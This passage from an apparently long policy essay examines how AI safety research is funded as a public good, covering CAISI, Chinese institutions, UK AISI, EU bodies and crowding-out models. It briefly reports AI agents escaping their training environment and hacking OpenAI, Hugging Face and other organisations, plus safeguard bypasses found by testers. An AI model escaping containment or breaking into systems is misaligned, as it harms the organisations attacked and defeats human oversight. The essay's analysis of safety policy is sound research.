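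CAISI also had little say in the government's largest decisions about AI models that year. According to Transformer, the administration's export controls on Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable came out of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, and CAISI seems to have run tests days before the controls took effect, but its findings apparently had little effect on the decision. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

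Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety work, so its sympathy for CAISI is unsurprising. But the Associated Press also reports the changes of director and the end of publication.

For other countries, the end of published assessments matters more than CAISI's flat budget of \$10 million a year. A laboratory in Shanghai or Paris could learn from a published assessment, but it gets nothing from one that stays inside the US government. CAISI therefore supplies less of the shared good for the same money, which a comparison of budgets would not show.

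CAISI's position was still weak in November. It had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump's preferred term for AI, but it had no permanent director and its funding was unchanged at \$10 million. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this will politicise CAISI's findings, while others think being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and money.

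### China's safety work

China's counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, it began in February 2025 as a network of people who already worked at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other institutions. The member institutions pay the salaries, and CnAISDA has no budget of its own to compare with CAISI's \$10 million.

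The state institutions that do most of China's safety work also develop AI models. The Beijing Academy does both, as does Shanghai AI Lab. The Shanghai lab has a dedicated safety programme and produces about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese research on frontier safety, but it also develops the InternLM models. To estimate China's total spending on safety, an outsider would have to separate safety work from capability work inside each laboratory, and for some projects that distinction is unclear even to the researchers.

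Independent groups have very little money. China has many rich people who could fund them, but they give much less to charity than wealthy Americans do. ChinaTalk cites a Forbes count of 539 Chinese billionaires worth \$2.2 trillion and 989 American ones worth \$8.4 trillion, a wealth ratio of about one to four. Charitable donations in 2023 were roughly \$21 billion in China and \$557 billion in the United States, a ratio of one to 27. Companies gave 77 percent of the Chinese total, and most donations went to established causes such as health and education.

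Two laws from 2016 help explain this. The Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and it places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The Overseas NGO Law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, supervised by the public-security authorities. In the years after that law, many Chinese nonprofits went from receiving 80 to 90 percent of their funding from abroad to receiving 80 to 90 percent from Chinese sources, according to research by Shawn Shieh cited by ChinaTalk. Foreign donors therefore can't easily fill the gap by funding Chinese safety researchers.

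Chinese companies have recently begun to do more on AI safety, and Thorbecke (2026) gives several examples in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests for severe risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek hired outsiders to assess whether one of its models could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of another model. Thorbecke contrasts these examples with an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, which found that only 3.6 percent, or about 31, came with a published safety report. The examples are evidence of more testing and disclosure, but they do not show how much the companies spend.

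### Donors and companies

Private donors in Western countries give far more to AI safety than the US government gives CAISI. ChinaTalk estimates their total at \$250 million to \$600 million a year. The range is wide partly because people define AI safety differently. Donors pay for training courses, policy campaigns and conferences as well as research. Some grants are undisclosed, and a grant from one fund to another can be counted twice.

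Announcements by single donors can also mislead. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away \$1 billion in 2026, but that sum covers all its causes, including life sciences. Even the part it calls "AI resilience" includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

ChinaTalk expects Western giving to AI safety to pass \$1 billion in 2027 if companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI go public and make more of their staff and investors rich. The commercial boom that speeds up AI development would then also pay for work on its dangers. Chinese researchers would receive little of that money directly, but they could read whatever the recipients published.

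Company spending is the largest gap in the record. Companies don't have to report safety as a separate expense, and some of it would be hard to separate, since training a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful. Safety work can also delay other work. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost", as it wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*. Safety budgets would not include the disadvantage to a company if a competitor got ahead during such a pause.

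The US government has recently asked companies to do more on safety at their own expense. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary September agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. This should increase private spending on safety, though the companies may keep much of what they learn to themselves.

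### The comparison with other AI spending

Government programmes for using AI are much larger than CAISI. The Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, offered \$293 million in awards in March 2026 (Liu, *Trump's \$293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, 2026). In July the government pledged \$5 billion for AI in the research it supports (Kovac, *U.S. pledges \$5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026). Several companies have promised the Genesis Mission \$2.4 billion in computing power, according to *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall.

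| Money | What it counts | Multiple of CAISI's \$10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Western philanthropy, \$250–600 million a year | Grants for research, training and policy work | 25 to 60 |
| Genesis Mission awards, \$293 million | Applying AI to science and technology, partly over three years | 29 |
| Companies' promise to Genesis, \$2.4 billion | Computing power, not cash | 240 |
| Federal pledge, \$5 billion | AI in government-backed research | 500 |

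These multiples are rough because the last three rows are not annual budgets. They also don't compare safety with capability directly. Using AI to design a battery, for example, doesn't make general AI systems more powerful, and the companies pay for most of the work that does. The gap between capability and safety spending is therefore probably larger than the table shows, but nobody outside the companies can calculate it.

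Townhall cites an estimate that leading developers use less than 40 percent of their computing power to serve customers, and attributes the rest to a race towards AI that improves itself. But the rest presumably also includes safety experiments and ordinary training, so the estimate doesn't show how much goes to safety or to the race.

### The dispute over "pacing the frontier"

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later found that its own models had broken into three other organisations that month. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that Google's Gemini and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi-K3 also went beyond what their testers intended. Because these incidents involved both American and Chinese models, neither country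 could treat the problem as purely foreign.

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies then signed a letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", or slow capability gains so that safety research can catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same case in a mid-September essay. Townhall reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported it within days.

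Amodei argued that the United States should keep restricting sales of the best AI chips to China, but also that a worldwide slowdown would need China's agreement. Beijing reacted mainly to the restrictions. A foreign ministry spokesperson condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called his essay a Cold War playbook, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

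President Trump rejected a slowdown too. He argued that regulation could help China overtake the United States, and wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" David Sacks, his former AI czar and still an adviser, said China had already refused to slow down. Sacks also thought no one could check whether China kept a promise to slow down, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

Sacks's point about verification is the most serious of these objections, because a state that slowed down alone could lose its lead. But it is also a reason to fund research on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues judged one of the safer areas for rivals to cooperate on.

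Chinese views varied more than the official reaction suggests. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a conference in Beijing that the two countries increasingly needed to cooperate on AI. A social media account linked to Chinese state media said the United States should first show that safety rules bind its own companies. Trump then reached a voluntary accord with six of those companies at the end of September, but his administration has not explained how it will check that they comply.

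### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May to pursue a dialogue on AI, but this had produced little by September. Their teams discussed AI again during trade talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington that month. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls these exchanges candid and constructive.

At the Washington summit, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working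 groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a somewhat broader plan in which the two sides would also exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. This exchange is closer to a shared good than a hotline is, because laboratories in both countries could adopt a better testing method.

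Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules that Monday to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

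Trump announced afterwards that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI, and that competition would not affect this agreement. He still called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

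The announced results are promises to talk, warn each other and keep humans in control. They fit the Cold War pattern of rivals cooperating where they have to give up or reveal little. Neither government has announced funding for research that both could use.

### How much of this rivalry explains

American officials clearly have China in mind when they resist slowing or regulating AI. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the administration says the country is in a race it intends to win. But a government can refuse to slow down and still pay for safety research. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July that CAISI could use more resources and stressed how hard it is to recruit experts who could earn far more in industry.

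Rivalry has even created some of CAISI's work. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for research on Chinese frontier models and, where appropriate, published evaluations of them (NIST, 2026). These evaluations could also help Chinese developers if they revealed faults the developers had missed.

CAISI's budget gives little support to the idea that rivalry keeps spending down. It was \$10 million under President Biden and stayed there under Trump, although the two presidents took very different approaches to AI. But it is hard to infer the causes of a budget that hasn't changed. Without the rivalry, Congress might have raised it as AI systems became more capable and CAISI had more to test.

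Broader budget politics offers a simpler explanation. The House committee's plan for 2027 would cut NIST by \$160 million, or roughly 14 percent, to about \$1 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). The same plan would cut the National Science Foundation by 20 percent, and the president had asked for 55 percent. The administration also wants to take \$707 million from the government's cybersecurity agency, which it accuses of censorship and waste, according to MeriTalk. Agencies lose money in such a budget whether or not they work on AI safety. Competition with China has not protected basic science either, even though officials justify the Genesis Mission by the need to stay ahead.

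Rivalry is a more plausible cause of the secrecy around CAISI's work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press (AP) that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. If so, competition with China could lead to fewer published findings without changing the budget. But the White House may also have wanted to spare American companies embarrassment, and it did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

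The Chinese rules that keep independent groups poor predate the current AI race. Corruption scandals and the government's wish to control grassroots organisations led to the Charity Law. The Overseas NGO Law reflects suspicion of foreign influence, including that of human rights groups, so broader rivalry with the West probably played a part. The laws don't explain why CnAISDA has no budget, since the Chinese government could fund it directly.

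Safety incidents seem to have changed what politicians ask for more than rivalry has. When Obernolte called for more money for CAISI, he cited the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI had disclosed the day before. In September, a Chinese policy framework on AI safety explicitly added the risk of losing control of AI. Chernobyl had a similar effect on nuclear safety, but new conventions followed it within five months, while CAISI's budget had not changed more than three months after OpenAI's disclosure.

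Companies also compete with rivals in their own country. OpenAI complained that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Many of its closest competitors are American, so that pressure would remain even if hostility between Washington and Beijing ended.

On this evidence, rivalry explains the refusal to slow down better than the small safety budgets. It may also explain some of the secrecy. Domestic politics more directly explains CAISI's funding and the lack of money for independent groups in China, but the available figures can't show how large an effect either rivalry or domestic politics has.

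### What data would separate the causes

Budget totals for two countries over three years are too few to test either explanation. More detailed records could provide a better test, especially where the explanations' predictions differ.

| Record | If rivalry is the main cause | If domestic politics is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's budget requests, and officials' reasons for changing them | Officials cite China when they refuse money | They cut CAISI along with the rest of NIST |
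| CAISI's unpublished assessments | Officials withhold findings that could help Chinese developers | They withhold findings that embarrass favoured companies |
| Chinese decisions on foreign grants | Authorities refuse AI safety more often than health or education | They refuse all three about equally often |
| Safety spending after a rival releases a strong model | It falls, or moves into secret work | It changes little until an election or an accident |

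The last test would need to cover many countries, because a single release could coincide with an election or an accident. It would also have to count public and restricted safety work separately, because a combined total would not show money moving from open research into classified testing.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, while the competition with China continues. If the new Congress raises CAISI's budget in 2027, the increase will be hard to attribute to weaker rivalry. The summer's incidents might still explain it better than the election does, since members of both parties already wanted to spend more.

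## Safety research paid for by the EU, the United Kingdom and other third parties

When a third party pays for AI safety research, the United States and China may pay for less of it themselves. Warr (1983) showed the strongest form of this crowding out, in which moving income from one contributor to another leaves the supply of a public good unchanged. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) generalised the result in *On the private provision of public goods* and analysed how far government spending on a good displaces private contributions.

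Suppose two states each have an income of 90 and a payoff of $\ln x + \ln G$, where $x$ is what the state keeps and $G$ is the total supply of the shared good. Each state gives until keeping another unit would benefit it as much as giving it, which happens when $x = G$. Each state therefore gives 30 and keeps 60. The table shows what happens when money moves between them or arrives from elsewhere.

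| Change | State 1 gives | State 2 gives | Other money | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| State 1 hands 20 to state 2 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 60 |
| State 1 hands 40 to state 2 | 0 | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| An agency takes 10 from each and spends it on the good | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| An outsider spends 30 of its own | 20 | 20 | 30 | 70 |

When state 1 transfers 20 to state 2, state 2 contributes 20 more to the shared good and state 1 contributes 20 less, so both keep what they kept before. This is Warr's result, and it fails when state 1 transfers 40, because state 1's contribution falls to zero before it can offset the full transfer.

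The agency does not raise total supply either, because each state subtracts its dues from its gift. On this reasoning, an international research fund financed by American and Chinese dues might add nothing to what the two countries would have spent anyway. A third party's money has more effect because it does not come from the rivals. Even so, a third-party contribution of 30 raises supply by only 10, because the two states cut their gifts by a total of 20.

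*Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2019) reviews the conditions behind these results. Neutrality holds only for transfers among contributors who all keep contributing. Cornes and Sandler found that taking money from non-contributors and giving it to a contributor can leave everyone better off. If two states that contribute nothing each give 1 to a third that does contribute, the third has 2 more to spend and will put some of it into the good. The two states that gave the money gain if the increase in the good is worth more than 1 to each of them.

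Crowding out is also weaker when donors care about their own contributions as well as the total. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) describe donors who get satisfaction from contributing and donors who benefit more from their own contributions than from anyone else's. A government that tests AI models learns things it would not learn from another government's report, so it has a reason to keep testing whatever others do. Barbieri and Malueg found that when contributors have private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one. The theory therefore can't give a general figure for how much of a third party's money adds to total funding.

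### A third party beside the two rivals

In the earlier illustration, two rivals each valued the shared good at $60 \ln G$ but stopped at a total of 40 because each feared falling behind ($r = 0.5$). A third party with no rival might value the good less, at $50 \ln G$, and pay 1 per unit. It would still want a higher total, 50, because the price is its only reason to limit spending.

If the rivals supply 40 units, the third party adds 10 to reach the 50 it wants. But the rivals want only 40 in total, so they cut back, and the third party fills the gap until it pays for all 50 and they pay nothing. Its 50 units raise total supply by only 10, from 40 to 50. The best amount for the three together is 170 (the sum of 60, 60 and 50), so most of the shortfall remains.

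The improvement also leaves the third party much worse off. Its payoff is 184.4 if it gives nothing and the rivals supply 40, but 145.6 if it supplies the 50 alone. Each rival's payoff rises from 201.3 to 234.7. The third party would be better off if it could convince the rivals that it would never pay for the good alone.

A third party could increase the supply of safety research by matching what the rivals give. Suppose it promises one unit for every four that the rivals provide, and nothing otherwise. The rivals still give 40 and the third party gives 10, so supply is 50 at a fifth of the earlier cost to the third party. All three are better off than they were without its money. If it matched them one for one, supply would be 80 and it would pay 40. The difficulty is convincing the rivals that it would withhold its money, because a government that fears a disaster will be tempted to pay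 even if they do nothing.

So far, each unit of research has cost the third party the same as it costs the rivals. A government without good access to the leading models, or without enough computing power, gets less research for its money. If it pays $c$ per unit, it wants total research of $50/c$ units.

| Cost per unit to the third party | Total it wants | Supply | What it spends |
|---|---|---|---|
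| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1.2 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 33.3 | 40 | 0 |

At a cost of 1.25 per unit, the third party wants exactly the 40 units that the rivals would supply without it. At any higher cost, it gives nothing. Just below 1.25, it spends a lot to achieve very little. For example, at a cost of 1.2 it pays 50 and raises supply by 1.7. Yet at a supply of 40, one more unit is worth 4.25 to the three together, so the work would be worth buying even at 1.5.

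The extra cost depends on who does the research, so a third party with poor access could reduce it by funding researchers with better access, including researchers in the rival countries.

The illustration exaggerates crowding out in one respect, because it treats all safety research as interchangeable. An American laboratory would not drop its study of deception in its own models because a British team published a test for hacking skills.

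### What the United Kingdom pays for

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models, according to Reid (2026) in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would raise AISI's annual budget to about £106 million if spread over three years, or £90 million if spread over five.

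Some of what AISI produces is a public good in the strict sense. Its testing software is free to use, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* is open to readers in any country. According to the report, AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, but safeguards were improving. For certain kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to defeat the safeguards differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. A developer in China can learn from this that much stronger safeguards are feasible, though not necessarily how to build them.

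AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million, and its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That averages at most £450,000 per project, and probably less, because AISI planned a second round of grants for the summer. Researchers also receive computing power and advice from AISI's scientists.

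The Alignment Project's backers include Australia's AI safety institute, a Canadian research institute, two British research funders, several charities, and the companies Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. British funding seems to have attracted this American money rather than crowding it out. OpenAI described the grant as a complement to its internal work, but an outsider can't tell whether it would otherwise have spent the money on other safety research.

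There is no sign that American public spending fell in response to AISI either. CAISI's annual appropriation from Congress stayed at \$10 million from 2024 to 2026, though a budget that small could not have fallen by much. Some Americans treat AISI as an example to follow. A legal researcher told Transformer that it would be good for the United States to be able to do what AISI does.

In the same October package, the British government announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million more, mostly in credits for their models, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Earlier warning of an outbreak would benefit every country, but this money helps protect against only one way of misusing AI and does little to make AI systems more reliable or easier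 to control.

Britain spends much more on making its AI industry competitive than on safety research. Its main public research funder has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is about £400 million a year, six times AISI's budget before the October increase. A separate £500 million fund invests in British AI companies. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* justifies this by saying the country must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker".

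Money does not seem to be AISI's tightest constraint. It has also managed to recruit. Transformer reports that it has more than three times CAISI's staff, and its leaders have included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of those researchers would presumably have done safety work at a company instead, so AISI's headcount overstates what it adds to the world's supply of safety research. Staff and advisers also leave. By October 2026, Geoffrey Irving was no longer AISI's chief scientist, and Matt Clifford, once the prime minister's AI adviser, was leading international affairs at Anthropic.

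### Access that Washington can withdraw

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company did not release it publicly. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings within six days, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI found that Mythos had significantly greater cyber capabilities than earlier models, but could not say for certain whether it could break into well-defended systems.

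Governments elsewhere in Europe had to rely on such published findings. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies about Mythos. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it could not test the model. A third party thus supplied these governments with findings they could not have produced themselves.

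AISI's access depended on the American government as well as on Anthropic. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the US *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggested that the order might be only the beginning of Washington treating AI development as a security matter.

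AISI had tested both models before the order, but it did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic launched it on 1 September. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes one official as saying this was "because they're American companies". The official added that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

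The block was not complete, since AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as OpenAI's first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability on the company's own scale, which made it an important model to test.

Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House reversed its policy in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. When a reporter asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

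In the illustration's terms, a decision in Washington can push AISI's cost per unit from below the dividing line to above it overnight. Extra UK Treasury funding does not protect against this. AISI kept working after it lost access to Mythos 5.1, and its budget rose the following month, so the illustration misses part of its motive. The government justified the increase mainly by the need to protect British infrastructure and public services, which it can't do by leaving the work to others.

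Losing access matters less for some kinds of research. Theoretical work on alignment needs no one's permission, and researchers can study how to supervise AI systems using models that anyone can download. Many Chinese models can be downloaded, so AISI can test them without asking their developers. The American government has the most influence over tests of the newest closed models and the least over the research that the Alignment Project funds.

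### Findings and the power to act on them

Companies' own reports are one measure of AISI's influence. In July 2026 Transformer compared OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 with Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable. Both listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found, and neither listed any from CAISI. AISI has therefore found faults that the developers thought worth reporting. The comparison with CAISI is weaker evidence, because American testers may share sensitive findings privately and each company decides what to publish.

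A company can also read AISI's findings and release its model anyway. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one member said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including some that could have drawn out instructions for making dangerous substances. The member complained that Anthropic had released the model regardless and asked for a legal power to delay such launches. The minister did not promise one, and answered that the government had used AISI's tests to advise British companies on their defences.

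It is unclear from the exchange how many of the weaknesses Anthropic fixed before release. AISI's budget paid for knowledge of the danger, which reached Anthropic, British companies and anyone who read the published findings, but Anthropic still decided whether to exercise restraint.

The EU has more legal power but less to test. Its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees advanced models, gained enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act in August 2026. By mid-October it had judged the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies requests for information about the summer's hacking incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers those incidents.

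These powers did not get European officials early access to Mythos. In May, after four or five meetings with Anthropic, the Commission still could not say whether it would get any access, while OpenAI had offered access to one of its models unprompted, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), but it could not access the newer Mythos 5.1, which had already been released.

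Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said the EU had itself to blame for being left out because it had not invested in the computing power needed to analyse a model like Mythos, according to El Heraldo's *La UE presiona a Anthropic para acceder a Mythos*. He may be right that this weakens the EU's case, but AISI had computing power and still lost its access in September. Combining British expertise with European legal powers might achieve more than either does alone, because AISI could identify the questions worth asking and the AI Office could require an answer.

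### European money and the example of CERN

European public money for AI safety is harder to add up than AISI's because it comes from EU research grants, the AI Office and national governments. The Commission has set aside modest sums specifically for safety. In 2025 the AI Office had just over 125 staff, whose duties also included promoting AI and robotics. It offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside technical help to assess the risks of advanced models.

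Much larger sums go to catching up with the United States and China. In February 2025 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models. She compared the plan to a "CERN for AI". In November 2025 the Commission launched RAISE, a €107 million pilot to help scientists use AI in their research. Neither programme is mainly for safety, although safety researchers could benefit from the computing power.

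The comparison is with CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in 1954. None of them could easily have afforded a leading accelerator alone. Members pay dues roughly in proportion to national income, so a state can't remain a member and free-ride on the others. CERN's founding convention excludes work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available, so non-members can use them too.

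CERN is also an encouraging precedent for third parties supplying shared goods. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was a member during the Cold War, but physicists from both took part in its research. Its openness had limits, however, and CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

An AI laboratory modelled on CERN would face two problems that CERN did not. Private companies own the leading AI models and can refuse to let outsiders examine them. AI also has more immediate military value than particle physics had in the 1950s, so a rule that the laboratory must publish everything would be harder to keep.

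A European laboratory could avoid the access problem by training its own frontier model, but this would cost far more. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that favours a "CERN for AI", estimated in 2025 that such an institution would need more than €30 billion in its first three years. CERN itself costs its members a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. Building a frontier model would also make Europe another competitor, and in Gan's race model an additional competitor makes every competitor hurry more.

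A laboratory that did only safety research would be cheaper and would not add to the race. It could work on downloadable models, methods for verifying agreements, and theory, none of which requires a third party to get permission from the US government. CERN's system of dues would suit it well, because cost hinders such work less than each government's hope that another will pay. But so far, European leaders have used CERN's name mainly for projects meant to make Europe stronger in AI.

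### Smaller institutes

Canada founded an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C\$50 million over five years, or C\$10 million a year, which is less than the American CAISI receives. Japan set up its institute in February 2024 within an existing government agency for information technology. Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute. In 2025 it also hosted a conference where researchers from American and Chinese institutions, among others, drew up shared priorities for safety research.

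Countries of this size are constrained by money, and even more by limited access to the models. In Norway, a centre for AI security at the Simula research laboratory compared Anthropic's published report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic reports and with reports by OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* aimed to assess how transparent and verifiable the documentation was, not to evaluate the models directly. Checking what companies disclose is useful and cheap, and anyone can read the results, but it can't reveal faults that a company missed or left out.

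A small institute can support more research with the same money by contributing to a larger fund, as Australia's did with the Alignment Project, because it does not have to pay to build its own expertise and testing facilities. But it gives up some control over how its money is spent, which may be why governments that can afford a national institute tend to want one.

### Whether third parties are neutral

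Britain presents itself as a neutral supplier. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" in setting common standards for frontier AI, and that he plans to make this the main subject of its G20 presidency in 2027. The claim to neutrality has some basis, because Britain has no company competing at the frontier of AI, according to Reid, and Burnham favours international rules that President Trump has rejected.

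Official documents describe the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as serving the UK and its allies. When the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, the technology secretary said the change would protect British citizens "and those of our allies" from people who would use AI against their institutions and way of life. The announcement by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also tied AISI more closely to the defence and intelligence services. AISI now says it informs policymakers in the UK and "allied governments". A Chinese official would have good reason to see it as part of a rival bloc.

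How much trust in the funder matters depends on the kind of work. If Britain publishes an alignment method or other finding, a Chinese laboratory can use it without trusting Britain, because its own researchers can check it. The same is true of open testing software, apart from the risk of a hidden flaw.

Trust in the supplier matters much more when the work involves inspecting someone's models or judging whether a country has kept a promise. A Chinese company would hardly give an unreleased model to AISI, which works with British intelligence and has an agreement with CAISI to share research and model testing. Even an ally can object to AISI because it is foreign. In September, the American government wanted its own systems secured before British testers saw the models, which is roughly what one would expect if it values being ahead of every other country, including its allies.

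The EU is further from Washington on regulation, which might make it look more independent to Beijing, but it is also a would-be competitor. It is spending billions to catch up, so it has a reason to keep to itself any safety method that makes its own models more capable or attractive, as the two great powers do. Its competition with the United States is milder than the rivalry between those two, since Europe is unlikely to see an American lead as a threat to its survival. In the illustration, this would give the EU a small positive $r$ instead of zero. With $a = 50$ and $r = 0.25$, it would want only 40 units, the same as the rivals, and would no longer add anything to the supply.

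Singapore and Switzerland are probably more acceptable to both sides, but they have less money and no frontier developers to regulate. They can host meetings and publish research. The third parties with the most expertise in costly tests of closed models are allies of the country whose companies own most of those models, and they get access largely because of that alliance.

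## Standards and scientific assessments from multilateral bodies

A technical standard becomes more valuable as more countries adopt it, whereas a country can profit from a research finding that nobody else uses. If laboratories everywhere test AI models in the same way, a hospital in Brazil can rely on results from California or Shanghai. Countries that adopt a standard therefore help its other users instead of free riding on them. States can still leave others to pay the experts who write the standard, but the greater danger is that rival groups of countries adopt incompatible standards.

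### When both sides want a common standard

Suppose the United States and China each choose between an American and a Chinese standard for testing AI models. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China uses the American standard | China uses the Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|
| The US uses the American standard | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |
| The US uses the Chinese standard | 0, 0 | 3, 5 |

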